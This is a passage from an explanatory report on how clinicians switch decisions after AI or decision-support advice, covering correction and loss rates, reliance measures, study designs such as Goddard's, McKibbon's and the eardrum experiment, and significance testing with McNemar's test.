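[*hl* + *d*(*c* − *l*)] ÷ [*hl* + (1 − *h*)*c*].

With Goddard's rates, the correction is tiny. Even the large overlap in the table, where *d* is 8%, would lower the net gain by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The original net-gain formula needs no correction because it uses the actual shares of cases in which the two disagree.

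In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled how people read X-ray films for cancer with a computer's help. They centred the model on this kind of overlap, and noted that most methods of assessing human reliability put less emphasis on it.

The data of Berger and colleagues suggest that shared errors are common. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and the disagreement figures imply that people alone were right in about 69%. If their errors had been independent, people and the AI would have disagreed in about 40% of cases, but they disagreed in only about a third. In the disputed cases, a second person who had not seen the advice was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently harder for people too.

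People may also misjudge how much weight to give the tool's agreement or disagreement. Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and seen the X-ray, while the AI has seen only the X-ray. A doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence counts the X-ray twice and may give the examination too little weight. Researchers call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes it from the simpler problem that the AI adds less information when its evidence overlaps with the doctor's.

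Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that a more capable AI can make the final decision worse when a person ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. In the model, the person adds up the evidence for and against an answer, including the AI's. If the person otherwise trusts the AI fully, this harm becomes possible once they already have more than half of the AI's evidence.

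In the extreme case, the person already has all of the AI's evidence and is right 80% of the time alone. Under the model's formula, as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to about 69%, the person's final accuracy falls from 80% to just under 79%, then recovers as the AI improves further. The loss is small and comes from a theoretical model, but it means that a tool's accuracy and its overlap with the clinician's evidence can both affect the correction and loss rates.

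### When there are more than two answers

When a clinician's answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the tool's, one of the two answers is right. When the clinician is choosing from dozens of drugs, the answers can differ and both be wrong, or both be right.

Two kinds of change can affect accuracy without appearing in the net-gain formula. A doctor who has chosen the wrong drug may see the system recommend a different wrong drug, reconsider and find the right one. A doctor who was right may switch to another suitable drug that the system recommends but get the dose wrong. A complete account would count the first as a gain and the second as a loss. Goddard's published counts do not list these changes separately, so her estimated rates may include a few of each.

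The equal-rates rule still holds if the doctor adopts the same share of the tool's right and wrong recommendations. The final accuracy is then a weighted average of the doctor's accuracy and the tool's, regardless of how many answers are available.

A low break-even accuracy is also easier to understand when a question has many possible answers. Advice that is right 48% of the time is far better than a guess for a doctor choosing among many drugs, but on a yes-or-no question it would be worse than a coin flip, and reversing it would make it more accurate.

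The break-even point can be even lower for tasks that allow several answers at once, such as Friedman's lists of diagnoses. In these tasks, clinicians can accept a correction with little risk of a loss, which lowers the ratio of *l* to *c*.

### When trust follows the tool's accuracy

The calculations so far keep the correction and loss rates constant as the advice improves. In practice, people may trust a better tool more and check it less. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to rely too much on highly accurate automation and too little on unreliable automation.

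If trust raises both rates in the same proportion, the break-even accuracy stays the same, because it depends only on their ratio, but the gain above it and the loss below it both grow. When a tool becomes more accurate, negative switches may also fall proportionally less than its error rate. Suppose Goddard's tool had been right 90% of the time instead of 70%, and this had raised the doctors' loss rate from 34% to 60%. The share of all cases with a negative switch would have fallen from 5.2% to 3.0%, although the tool made only a third as many errors. Even if the doctors had accepted every piece of wrong advice that contradicted a correct decision, the share would have been 5.0%.

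Greater trust in a tool can reduce its net benefit if it mainly raises the loss rate. For example, doctors who are right 90% of the time alone might use a tool that is 80% accurate. If they check its advice carefully, with a correction rate of 50% and a loss rate of 5%, their accuracy rises by 3.1 percentage points. If a new version is 90% accurate but they check it less carefully, the correction rate might rise to 80% and the loss rate to 60%. The net gain would then fall to 1.8 points, even though the advice had improved. A hospital that knew only the accuracy of the two versions would expect the new one to help more.

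It is not clear how closely people's behaviour follows a tool's accuracy. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. People responded to the two models in nearly the same way. Clinicians who work with one tool for months would have more opportunity than these participants to learn how often it is wrong. For a tool already in use, measuring the correction and loss rates again after each major update is safer than assuming they have stayed the same.

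## Following advice too often, or following the wrong advice

Goddard's main test of whether doctors relied on the tool too much was to count negative switches, in which a doctor gave up a correct prescription after wrong advice. There were 27, so by that test the doctors did rely on it too much. But they were right 50.4% of the time alone and 58.3% with advice, while the advice was right 70% of the time. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would have been right more often than the average participant, which suggests that the doctors relied on the tool too little.

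### Missed corrections in Goddard's experiment

Across all 520 cases, the advice was right in 364 and the doctors' final prescriptions were right in 303. Doctors would therefore have been right in 61 more cases if they had accepted all the advice. This would have corrected about 113 wrong prescriptions where the doctor did not take correct advice, but replaced about 52 correct prescriptions, which the doctor had kept despite wrong advice, with wrong ones.

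The estimate of 113 assumes that the tool's errors were unrelated to the doctors' errors. Even without that assumption, doctors must have seen correct advice and still finished with a wrong prescription in at least 61 cases, because the advice was right 364 times and the final prescription only 303 times. This minimum is more than twice the number of negative switches.

It would be unfair to conclude that the doctors should have accepted all the advice, because Goddard had warned them that some of it might be incorrect, and she chose the 70% accuracy rate. Had she set it below their break-even point of about 48%, doctors with the same correction and loss rates would have done better to ignore the tool. Whether doctors rely on a tool too much or too little therefore depends on its accuracy as well as their behaviour.

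### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring the two kinds of mistake separately. Relative AI reliance is the correction rate. Relative self-reliance is the share of right decisions that people keep after wrong advice, or one minus the loss rate. Goddard's doctors scored about 38% on the first and 66% on the second. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will in practice, because some of a tool's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

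The two measures also give a condition for beating the tool alone. Provided that nobody changes their mind when the tool agrees with them, a clinician with advice does better than the tool if

relative self-reliance × P(clinician right, advice wrong) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × P(clinician wrong, advice right).

The left side is the share of cases in which the clinician rightly resisted the tool, and the right side is the share of missed corrections. In Goddard's experiment these were about 52 and 113 cases, so the doctors using the tool were less accurate than the tool alone. They were still more accurate than they had been without it, with 68 positive switches against 27 negative ones. To beat the tool without changing their loss rate, they would have needed a correction rate above 71%, almost double their actual rate.

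Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. For half of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

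| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

These participants kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 70.4% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was correct, so it is doubtful that the 71.9% is a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, which is how the researchers interpreted it. With the highlighted words, the figures were 69.5% and 61.1%, so this group may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though the rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

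People who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. An intervention that only makes people more willing to follow advice would have the same effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of appropriate choices by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

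### The rational baseline and benchmark

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance describe what people did, but not how much better anyone could have done with the same information. Guo and colleagues address this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They start from the reliance level, the probability that a person takes the advice when it differs from their own decision, and then calculate two reference scores.

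The rational baseline is the accuracy of the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own decision or always taking the advice. In Goddard's experiment, always taking the advice was better, so the baseline is the tool's accuracy of 70%.

The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own decision and the advice, knows how likely the decision and the advice are to be right in a case like this one, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. This decision-maker still makes mistakes, because the more likely answer is sometimes wrong. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing, case by case, between their own decision and the advice.

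To find out why real people fall short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues add a third score. They ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to take advice exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the best cases in which to take it. This divides the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

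discrimination loss = (ideal score at the person's reliance level − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline).

Reliance loss comes from taking advice too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from taking it in the wrong cases.

#### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 scans. They agree on 60 scans and are right about 50 of those. They disagree on 20 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones. The tool is right about 16 of these sharp scans, and the clinician is right about 16 of the blurred ones. After seeing the advice, the clinician switches to the tool's answer on 10 of the sharp scans and 5 of the blurred ones. Within each group, the clinician cannot tell when the tool is right.

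| Way of deciding | Advice taken in the 40 disagreements | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first decision | 0 | 70 |
| Always take the advice | 40 | 70 |
| The clinician | 10 sharp, 5 blurred | 73 |
| Ideal decision-maker limited to 15 | 15 sharp | 79 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 20 sharp | 82 |

The baseline is 70 correct answers and the benchmark is 82, a possible gain of 12. The clinician takes advice 15 times instead of 20, which loses 3 of the 12, a reliance loss of 25%. Taking it on some of the wrong scans loses another 6, a discrimination loss of 50%. The clinician therefore gains only 3 correct answers over the baseline.

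Telling this clinician to trust the tool more could raise or lower accuracy. Accepting its advice five more times would bring the reliance level to the ideal. On average, this would add 3 correct answers if all five scans were sharp and lose 3 if all five were blurred.

The clinician follows advice too rarely overall but still makes 6 negative switches on average. Four of these are on blurred scans, where the clinician would have done better to ignore the tool.

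#### Which loss was larger for Goddard's doctors?

Goddard did not publish enough detail to calculate the benchmark, but two extreme assumptions give a rough answer. If the doctors had no way to tell right advice from wrong, their best policy was to accept all of it, and the shortfall of 61 cases came entirely from accepting too little of it.

Suppose an ideal doctor could have spotted every piece of wrong advice. That doctor would have been right in about 443 cases, failing only where both the first prescription and the advice were wrong. The real doctors took the advice in about 95 of the cases where either the first prescription or the advice was right, but not both. An ideal doctor who took advice in only 95 of those cases would have been right in about 357 cases overall. By this calculation, the doctors lost 86 cases by taking advice too seldom and 54 by taking the wrong advice. Too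 little reliance was the larger problem under either assumption.

The truth was probably somewhere in between, because doctors who remembered the details of a case could sometimes have seen that the advice was wrong.

#### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three existing experiments, none of them medical. In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone scored higher than people with its help in almost every version of the experiment. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting the people, so the participants had almost no chance of outperforming the AI, however sensibly they treated its advice.

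The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people took the advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from taking the advice on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would have done little good.

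In the third, Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The size of the discrimination loss depends heavily on how well the ideal decision-maker could have done, which is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used a method that assumes the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the observed outcomes, which sets the benchmark too high and probably exaggerates the loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases together, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

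### Judging the choice or the outcome

In the worked example, even the ideal decision-maker makes negative switches. It takes the tool's answer on all 20 sharp scans, which corrects 16 wrong decisions and overturns 4 right ones. Many researchers define over-reliance as accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, so they would count those four switches as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues object that this judges a choice by its outcome instead of by what the clinician could have known. The tool was right on about four in five of the disputed sharp scans, and nothing distinguished those from the scans where it was wrong. A clinician who refused its advice on all of them would have avoided 4 negative switches and missed 16 corrections.

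The usual definition can also lead researchers to contradict themselves. When people with an AI's help do worse than the AI alone, this suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who then count accepted errors often conclude that the main problem is too much reliance. The definition also treats accepting wrong advice when the decision was nearly a toss-up the same as accepting it when the person had every reason to reject it.

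Clinicians, though, are responsible for each patient. Even if deferring to a computer is sensible on average, that doesn't help a patient who received the wrong drug because the doctor deferred. Schemmer and colleagues point out that, ethically, it makes a major difference whether AI advice led a person to make an error or the person would have made it anyway. A hospital that wants to prevent harm needs to count the four overturned decisions, even if no reasonable clinician could have avoided them. It could reduce such errors with a better tool or a second check instead of blaming the doctor.

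Guo and colleagues define performance by a score, which could reflect harm to patients as well as accuracy, so the ideal decision-maker can also weigh some errors more heavily than others. If each mistake the tool introduced on sharp scans were five times as harmful as each one it corrected, the ideal decision-maker would ignore the tool even there, since 4 × 5 is more than 16.

It is also debatable what a person "could have known". The students whom Lyell and colleagues tested had a drug reference that would have shown which alerts were wrong, but looking up every drug takes time. Most of the students' errors look avoidable if the ideal decision-maker checks everything, but many look reasonable if it uses only what is already on the screen. Guo and colleagues' formulas cannot determine how much checking to expect of a clinician, so someone has to make that judgment separately.

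### Measures of technology dominance

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) developed another set of measures and illustrated them with four medical case studies. They called a tool's influence on people's decisions "technology dominance" and divided it into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. They sorted cases into eight patterns by whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were each right.

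Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, counted all eight. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden, who classified each as a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order with advice from a fictitious AI, which was right about 18 of the 21.

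| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 411 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 44 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 746 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 784 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 174 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 148 |
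| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 284 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 2,848 |

The names take some getting used to. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, is an ordinary correction.

From these counts we can directly calculate the rates that we could only estimate from Goddard's figures. The correction rate was 51% (784 of 1,530) and the loss rate was 54% (174 of 322). Participants missed 746 corrections, about four for each right decision they abandoned after wrong advice, close to the ratio in Goddard's experiment. They too would have done better by accepting all the advice, since the invented AI was right 86% of the time and they were right 75% of the time with its help.

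However, the published figures do not quite agree. The eight counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, not the reported 75%. The discrepancy is confined to photographs for which the AI gave correct advice, so the loss rate is probably reliable. But the count of 746 missed corrections may be too high, and so may the count of 284 cases in which people abandoned a correct answer that the AI had supported.

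Hedman and colleagues report an automation bias of 1.2, and interpret values above 1 as showing that the AI misled people. The 1.2 matches the number of right decisions lost after wrong advice divided by the number kept (174 ÷ 148). On this scale, 1 means that people gave up half of the right decisions that the AI contradicted. The most experienced doctors gave up about 47% of theirs, even though their score of 0.9 is below 1.

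A low score can also reflect stubbornness. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, developed further measures because agreement with an AI does not show how much the AI influenced a decision. They found that the AI influenced decisions about X-rays the most. With MRI scans, people kept to their first judgement so strongly that they undermined the AI's potential benefit.

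### One experiment, three rates of over-reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on what to measure. Ten considered only the advice and the final decision, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance approach.

The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. Under the traditional view, every wrong final decision after wrong advice is over-reliance. In the eardrum experiment, this happened in 585 of the 777 cases with wrong advice, a rate of 75%. But in 411 of the 585, the participant had been wrong before seeing the advice. Counting only cases where the participant had been right at first gives the loss rate of 54%. An appendix to the review uses a third definition, dividing the right decisions lost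 by all initial disagreements, which gives about 9%.

Of the 22 experiments in the review, thirteen measured over-reliance separately, but only eight measured under-reliance. When an experiment reports only over-reliance, a tool can look safer simply because people have stopped following its advice. Twenty of the experiments also used lay participants, often on tasks outside their experience, so the results provide little evidence about how well clinicians distinguish good advice from bad.

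## How study design changes the count

Whether clinicians record a decision before seeing advice, and how soon the advice follows, affects how many negative switches a study finds, even if clinicians respond to the advice in the same way. The doctors in Goddard's study saw the tool's advice straight after writing each prescription. In the eardrum experiment, participants classified all 21 photographs before seeing any of them again with advice. Lyell and colleagues did not ask participants for a decision before showing the advice.

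| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before and after advice in one sitting | Which decisions each clinician changed | Some changes would have happened without advice, and giving a first answer may alter the response to it |
| Readings with and without the tool, weeks apart | The change in accuracy when clinicians see the advice from the start | Ordinary inconsistency looks like switching |
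| Separate groups or conditions with right, wrong or no advice | How many extra errors wrong advice causes | Nobody knows which clinicians would have been right alone |

### Background switching

McKibbon measured background switching in her 2013 experiment on PubMed, the free search service for MEDLINE.

The 111 primary care physicians who finished the experiment first answered 14 yes-or-no questions. One was whether folic acid supplements prevent cardiovascular events in high-risk adults (they do not). Each physician then searched for evidence on four of the questions, normally two they had answered correctly and two incorrectly, without knowing which were which. They searched for half of these on PubMed's main screen and half through Clinical Queries, a filter that favours rigorous studies. Finally, they answered all 14 questions again. Their answers to the other questions show how often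 they changed their minds without searching.

| | No search | Main screen | Clinical Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 65.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Right to wrong, share of all answers | 4.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Wrong to right, share of all answers | 3.1% | 20.5% | 17.7% |
| Share of right answers lost | 6% | 19% | 18% |
| Share of wrong answers corrected | 9% | 41% | 36% |

Physicians had more right answers to lose among the questions they did not search for, so subtracting the 4.0% from the 9.5% would be a mistake. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison. Before the main-screen searches, physicians had 111 answers right and 109 wrong. At the background rates, they would have lost about 7 of the right answers and corrected about 10 of the wrong ones without searching. With searching, they lost 21 and corrected 45.

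About 14 losses and 35 corrections therefore remain after subtraction, or two-thirds of the negative switches and nearly four-fifths of the positive ones. As shares of all main-screen searches, these are 6.5% and 16%. The net gain falls from 10.9 percentage points to about 9.5. (McKibbon gives the unadjusted gain as 11.4 points, apparently because she rounded the starting accuracy to exactly 50%.)

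The net gain falls because half of the answers chosen for searching were wrong. The physicians would have gained about 1.4 points just by answering those questions again, even though their accuracy on the unsearched questions fell from 65.4% to 64.6%. Any study that selects cases its clinicians have just got wrong will tend to show some improvement from repeat answering alone.

Subtraction gives the number of extra switches but doesn't show which ones the search caused. A search may also have confirmed some answers that physicians would otherwise have changed. The share of right answers lost was 13 percentage points higher with a main-screen search than without one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 20 points. Allowing for repeated answers by the same physicians would probably widen that interval.

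Background switching also varied widely between questions. Forty-five physicians correctly answered, without searching, that treating gum disease in pregnancy does not reduce the risk of preterm delivery, but 10 of them (22%) later changed to the wrong answer. That was more than the share of right answers lost after a search. An experiment made up of such questions could produce many negative switches without any advice.

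If Goddard's doctors had been as changeable as McKibbon's physicians, about 16 of their 27 negative switches would have been background switches. That estimate is probably too high, because Goddard's doctors had only just written the prescription when the tool gave them the option to change it. McKibbon's physicians answered 14 questions and made four searches before returning to the questions, so they may have forgotten some of their first answers.

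Participants in the eardrum experiment also switched without wrong advice, abandoning about 9% of the right answers that the AI supported. The published count may be too high, but it suggests that some of the right answers lost after wrong advice would have been lost anyway.

### The second-look effect

A second attempt can be better than the first simply because the clinician had more time to think. Goddard calls this the second-look effect and cites Friedman's explanation that the extra time may help people remember. A second look should correct more errors than it introduces, unlike random changes of mind. A study without a control group will count those corrections as effects of the tool.

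McKibbon's physicians changed wrong answers more readily than right ones on questions they did not search, which hints that a second look helps. They still gained nothing overall, because they started with almost twice as many right answers as wrong ones. A second look might help more with a difficult X-ray, where the reader can find something new, than with a question of fact. Goddard's doctors could not reread the case, but they could still think about it again.

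The best control is a group that answers the same cases twice, with the same interval between answers but no advice. If those clinicians can also reread the notes, the comparison accounts for both background switching and the effect of a second look at the case.

### When the first answer changes reliance

Asking clinicians for a first answer may change how they treat the advice. Someone who has committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to reverse it, or better prepared to notice wrong advice. In either case, the measured loss rate would not apply to a tool that shows its advice immediately.

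Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise them.

Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that had initially differed from the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for radiologists who had seen the flag from the start.

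The AI flagged findings when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump at the threshold in how often radiologists reported them would show the flag's influence. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 for those who gave their own answer before seeing them.

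Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice seemed less influenced by it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree, their accuracy was 66% when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for radiologists who did not answer first. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 94%, compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 90% and 91%, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

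In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern of agreement. They gave doctors 82 difficult hormone-related cases and a language-model tool that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses before seeing the tool's suggestions, while three other specialists and three residents had the suggestions from the start.

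The doctors who answered before seeing the AI's suggestions ended up closer to the AI. Depending on the doctor, either the doctor or the AI was right and the other wrong in 6% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 37% for doctors who had the suggestions from the start. Accuracy was again similar in the two groups.

The tasks may explain why these results differ. Fogliato's radiologists were experts doing familiar work, and to change an answer they had to reopen a report they had just completed. Huang's junior specialists, working alone, got only about a third of the diagnoses right, and they were asked to diagnose each case again after reading the AI's suggestions. Both experiments also used small groups, and Huang and colleagues compared different doctors, so individual habits could explain some of the difference.

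A before-and-after experiment is most informative about tools that clinicians consult for a second opinion. The loss rate could be higher or lower for advice that appears as soon as the clinician opens the case. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US FDA's guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, lists the timing of the marks among the factors that can affect results.

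### Readings weeks apart

Alternatively, clinicians can read the same cases twice, once alone and once with the tool, with a gap between readings long enough for them to forget the cases. A pathology experiment covered in the next section used a gap of two weeks. With this design, clinicians can see the advice from the start of the reading with the tool, without having just committed to an answer.

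The disadvantage of comparing two separate readings is that any difference between them looks like a switch. Suppose a pathologist gets a borderline slide right 80% of the time, and that the two readings are independent. With no advice at either reading, the pathologist will go from right to wrong in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of pairs, and from wrong to right in another 16%. The net gain is zero, but the study would count a switch in 32% of pairs.

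Real readers can be this inconsistent. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which 751 pathologists learned to score a protein used to choose cancer drugs. When they scored the same samples on two days, 4.1% of the results changed at one cutoff and 8.6% at another, though the teaching may account for some of the changes.

Longer gaps between readings may bring more disagreement. According to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread breast biopsies after six months agreed with their own earlier diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, but in only 53% of cases of benign tissue with abnormal cells. A study that counted every changed diagnosis as a response to the tool would exaggerate the tool's influence.

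This inconsistency matters less for the net gain, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel. Researchers can have half of the clinicians use the tool at the first reading and half at the second, so that practice or remembered cases do not favour one condition. But to count the switches the tool caused, they would need some clinicians to do both readings without it.

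### Experiments without a first answer

Lyell and colleagues avoided these problems by comparing prescriptions written with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with no software. Each of the 120 students worked under all three conditions, with different patients in each, and the researchers randomly assigned patients to conditions.

The published summary is easy to misread because it gives three differences in percentage points as percentages, as the underlying error rates show. For the simple scenarios, it reports that correct alerts reduced omission errors (missing the dangerous drug) by 38.3% and that incorrect alerts increased them by 33.3%. It also gives a figure of 65.8% for commission errors (leaving out the safe drug).

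| Simple scenarios | No software | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Left out the safe drug | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |

In relative terms, correct alerts reduced omission errors by 84% and incorrect alerts increased them by 73%. Commission errors rose by 65.8 percentage points, from 3.3% to 69.2%. Lyell and colleagues also report that total prescribing errors fell by 58.8% with correct alerts, from 320 to 132, and rose by 86.6% with incorrect ones, from 320 to 597.

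Nobody recorded a first answer, but these figures put a lower limit on the loss rate. Without software, 54.2% of students noticed the dangerous drug, and incorrect software reduced this by 33.3 points. So at least 61% (33.3 ÷ 54.2) of the students who would have noticed the drug on their own missed it when the software was wrong. The true share is higher if the software also led some students to notice a drug they would otherwise have missed. For the safe drug, the minimum is 68%.

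These minimums are about twice the loss rate estimated for Goddard's doctors. Lyell's students had less experience, and many may not have formed an opinion about the drug before the software influenced them. If a student would have decided correctly after checking the drug reference but trusted the software instead, the wrong advice prevented a correct decision rather than reversing one. Before-and-after studies cannot detect this kind of loss, because clinicians in those studies first decide without the software.

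Comparisons between conditions can also miss the effects of longer use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changed as people gained experience with the tool. The problem is worst when a trial randomises individual decisions, so that the same doctor sees advice for some patients but not others.

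Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and doctors who always use it gradually become 20 percentage points more likely to follow its answer, right or wrong. A long trial that shows advice for half of the patients gives doctors only half of that exposure. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect on accuracy by 8 points. It would also underestimate how often doctors follow wrong advice by 10 points.

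Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with established ones would show whether reliance changes, and comparing clinicians who have just lost the tool with those who never had it would show whether their own skills have changed. The trial would need many clinicians and would not show which patients would have received a correct decision without advice.

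### Deliberately raised error rates

Researchers studying negative switches have to give clinicians enough wrong advice to observe them. If Goddard's tool had been wrong 5% of the time, her 26 doctors would have received wrong advice in 26 of their 520 cases, and would have been right before seeing it in about 13 of those. At the estimated loss rate of 34%, they would have made four or five negative switches. To observe 27 switches, she would have needed about 150 doctors.

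One researcher chose an error rate of 30%, partly because an aviation study suggested that people become more alert to mistakes when a system is wrong more often than that. Lyell and colleagues made the software wrong more often, in three of the six scenarios where it was active. Fogliato and colleagues did not change the AI's output, but they selected more X-rays on which radiologists had disagreed.

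The loss rate from these experiments is easier to apply to ordinary practice than the share of all cases, though it may be too low for a more reliable tool that clinicians trust more.

The timing of the first mistake might matter too. Goddard discusses research by Wickens and Xu suggesting that a system's first failure can reduce trust more than later ones, although the evidence is mixed. If so, two experiments with the same error rate could produce different loss rates if participants saw the first mistake at different points.

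### Disputed reference answers

Whether a switch counts as negative depends on which answer the researchers consider correct. Fogliato and colleagues judged X-ray readings against the majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists. Those radiologists agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), so some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable readings.

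When positive switches outnumber negative ones, random errors in the reference answers distort the negative count by a larger percentage. Suppose clinicians make 20 positive and 5 negative switches on yes-or-no questions, and the reference is wrong for a random 10% of cases. On average, 2 positive switches will be counted as negative and 0.5 negative switches as positive. The researchers will therefore count 18.5 positive and 6.5 negative switches, which makes the negative count 30% too high and reduces the net gain from 15 cases to 12.

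McKibbon reduced uncertainty about the correct answers by basing them on recent systematic reviews and dropping questions that physicians considered controversial. Lyell and colleagues chose drugs that were clearly unsafe for the patient, and a pharmacist rated the potential harm of each error. Using only cases with clear answers makes the count more reliable but excludes the debatable cases in which doctors may most want advice.

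Marking can introduce further errors. Huang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.1, to judge whether each diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis. If a doctor only rewords a diagnosis after reading the AI's suggestion, and the model marks one version correct and the other wrong, the study will record a switch that did not happen.

Some decisions may not fit the categories of right and wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how clinicians managed blood pressure and circulation in patients with severe infections. In these complex cases, both the clinicians' decisions and the AI's recommendations were often less than ideal, and clinicians sometimes adapted the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it. A doctor who moves a dose halfway towards a bad recommendation has made the treatment worse, but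 a simple count of switches might not include that change.

### Testing the difference

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether positive and negative switches differ by more than chance. It ignores cases that were right both times or wrong both times, since those don't affect the net gain. If the tool made no difference to accuracy, the remaining cases should divide about equally between the two kinds of switch. The test statistic is

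(positive switches − negative switches)² ÷ (positive switches + negative switches).

McNemar's statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time, provided that the cases are independent and there are enough switches. It is 8.7 for McKibbon's main-screen searches, which had 45 switches to a correct answer and 21 away from one. It is only 0.09 for McKibbon and Fridsma's earlier study, which had six switches to a correct answer and five away from one.

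The same net gain is harder to distinguish from chance when clinicians switch often in both directions. Suppose researchers tried the invented tools A and B from the start of this report on 1,000 cases instead of 100. Tool A would produce 60 positive and 10 negative switches, and tool B would produce 250 and 200. Both would have a net gain of 5 points, but the test statistic would be 35.7 for tool A and 5.6 for tool B.

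McNemar's test does not show whether advice caused the negative switches. A tool could cause many of them and still get a clearly favorable result because it caused even more corrections. To test for harm from wrong advice, researchers have to compare the negative switches with those in a group that received no advice.

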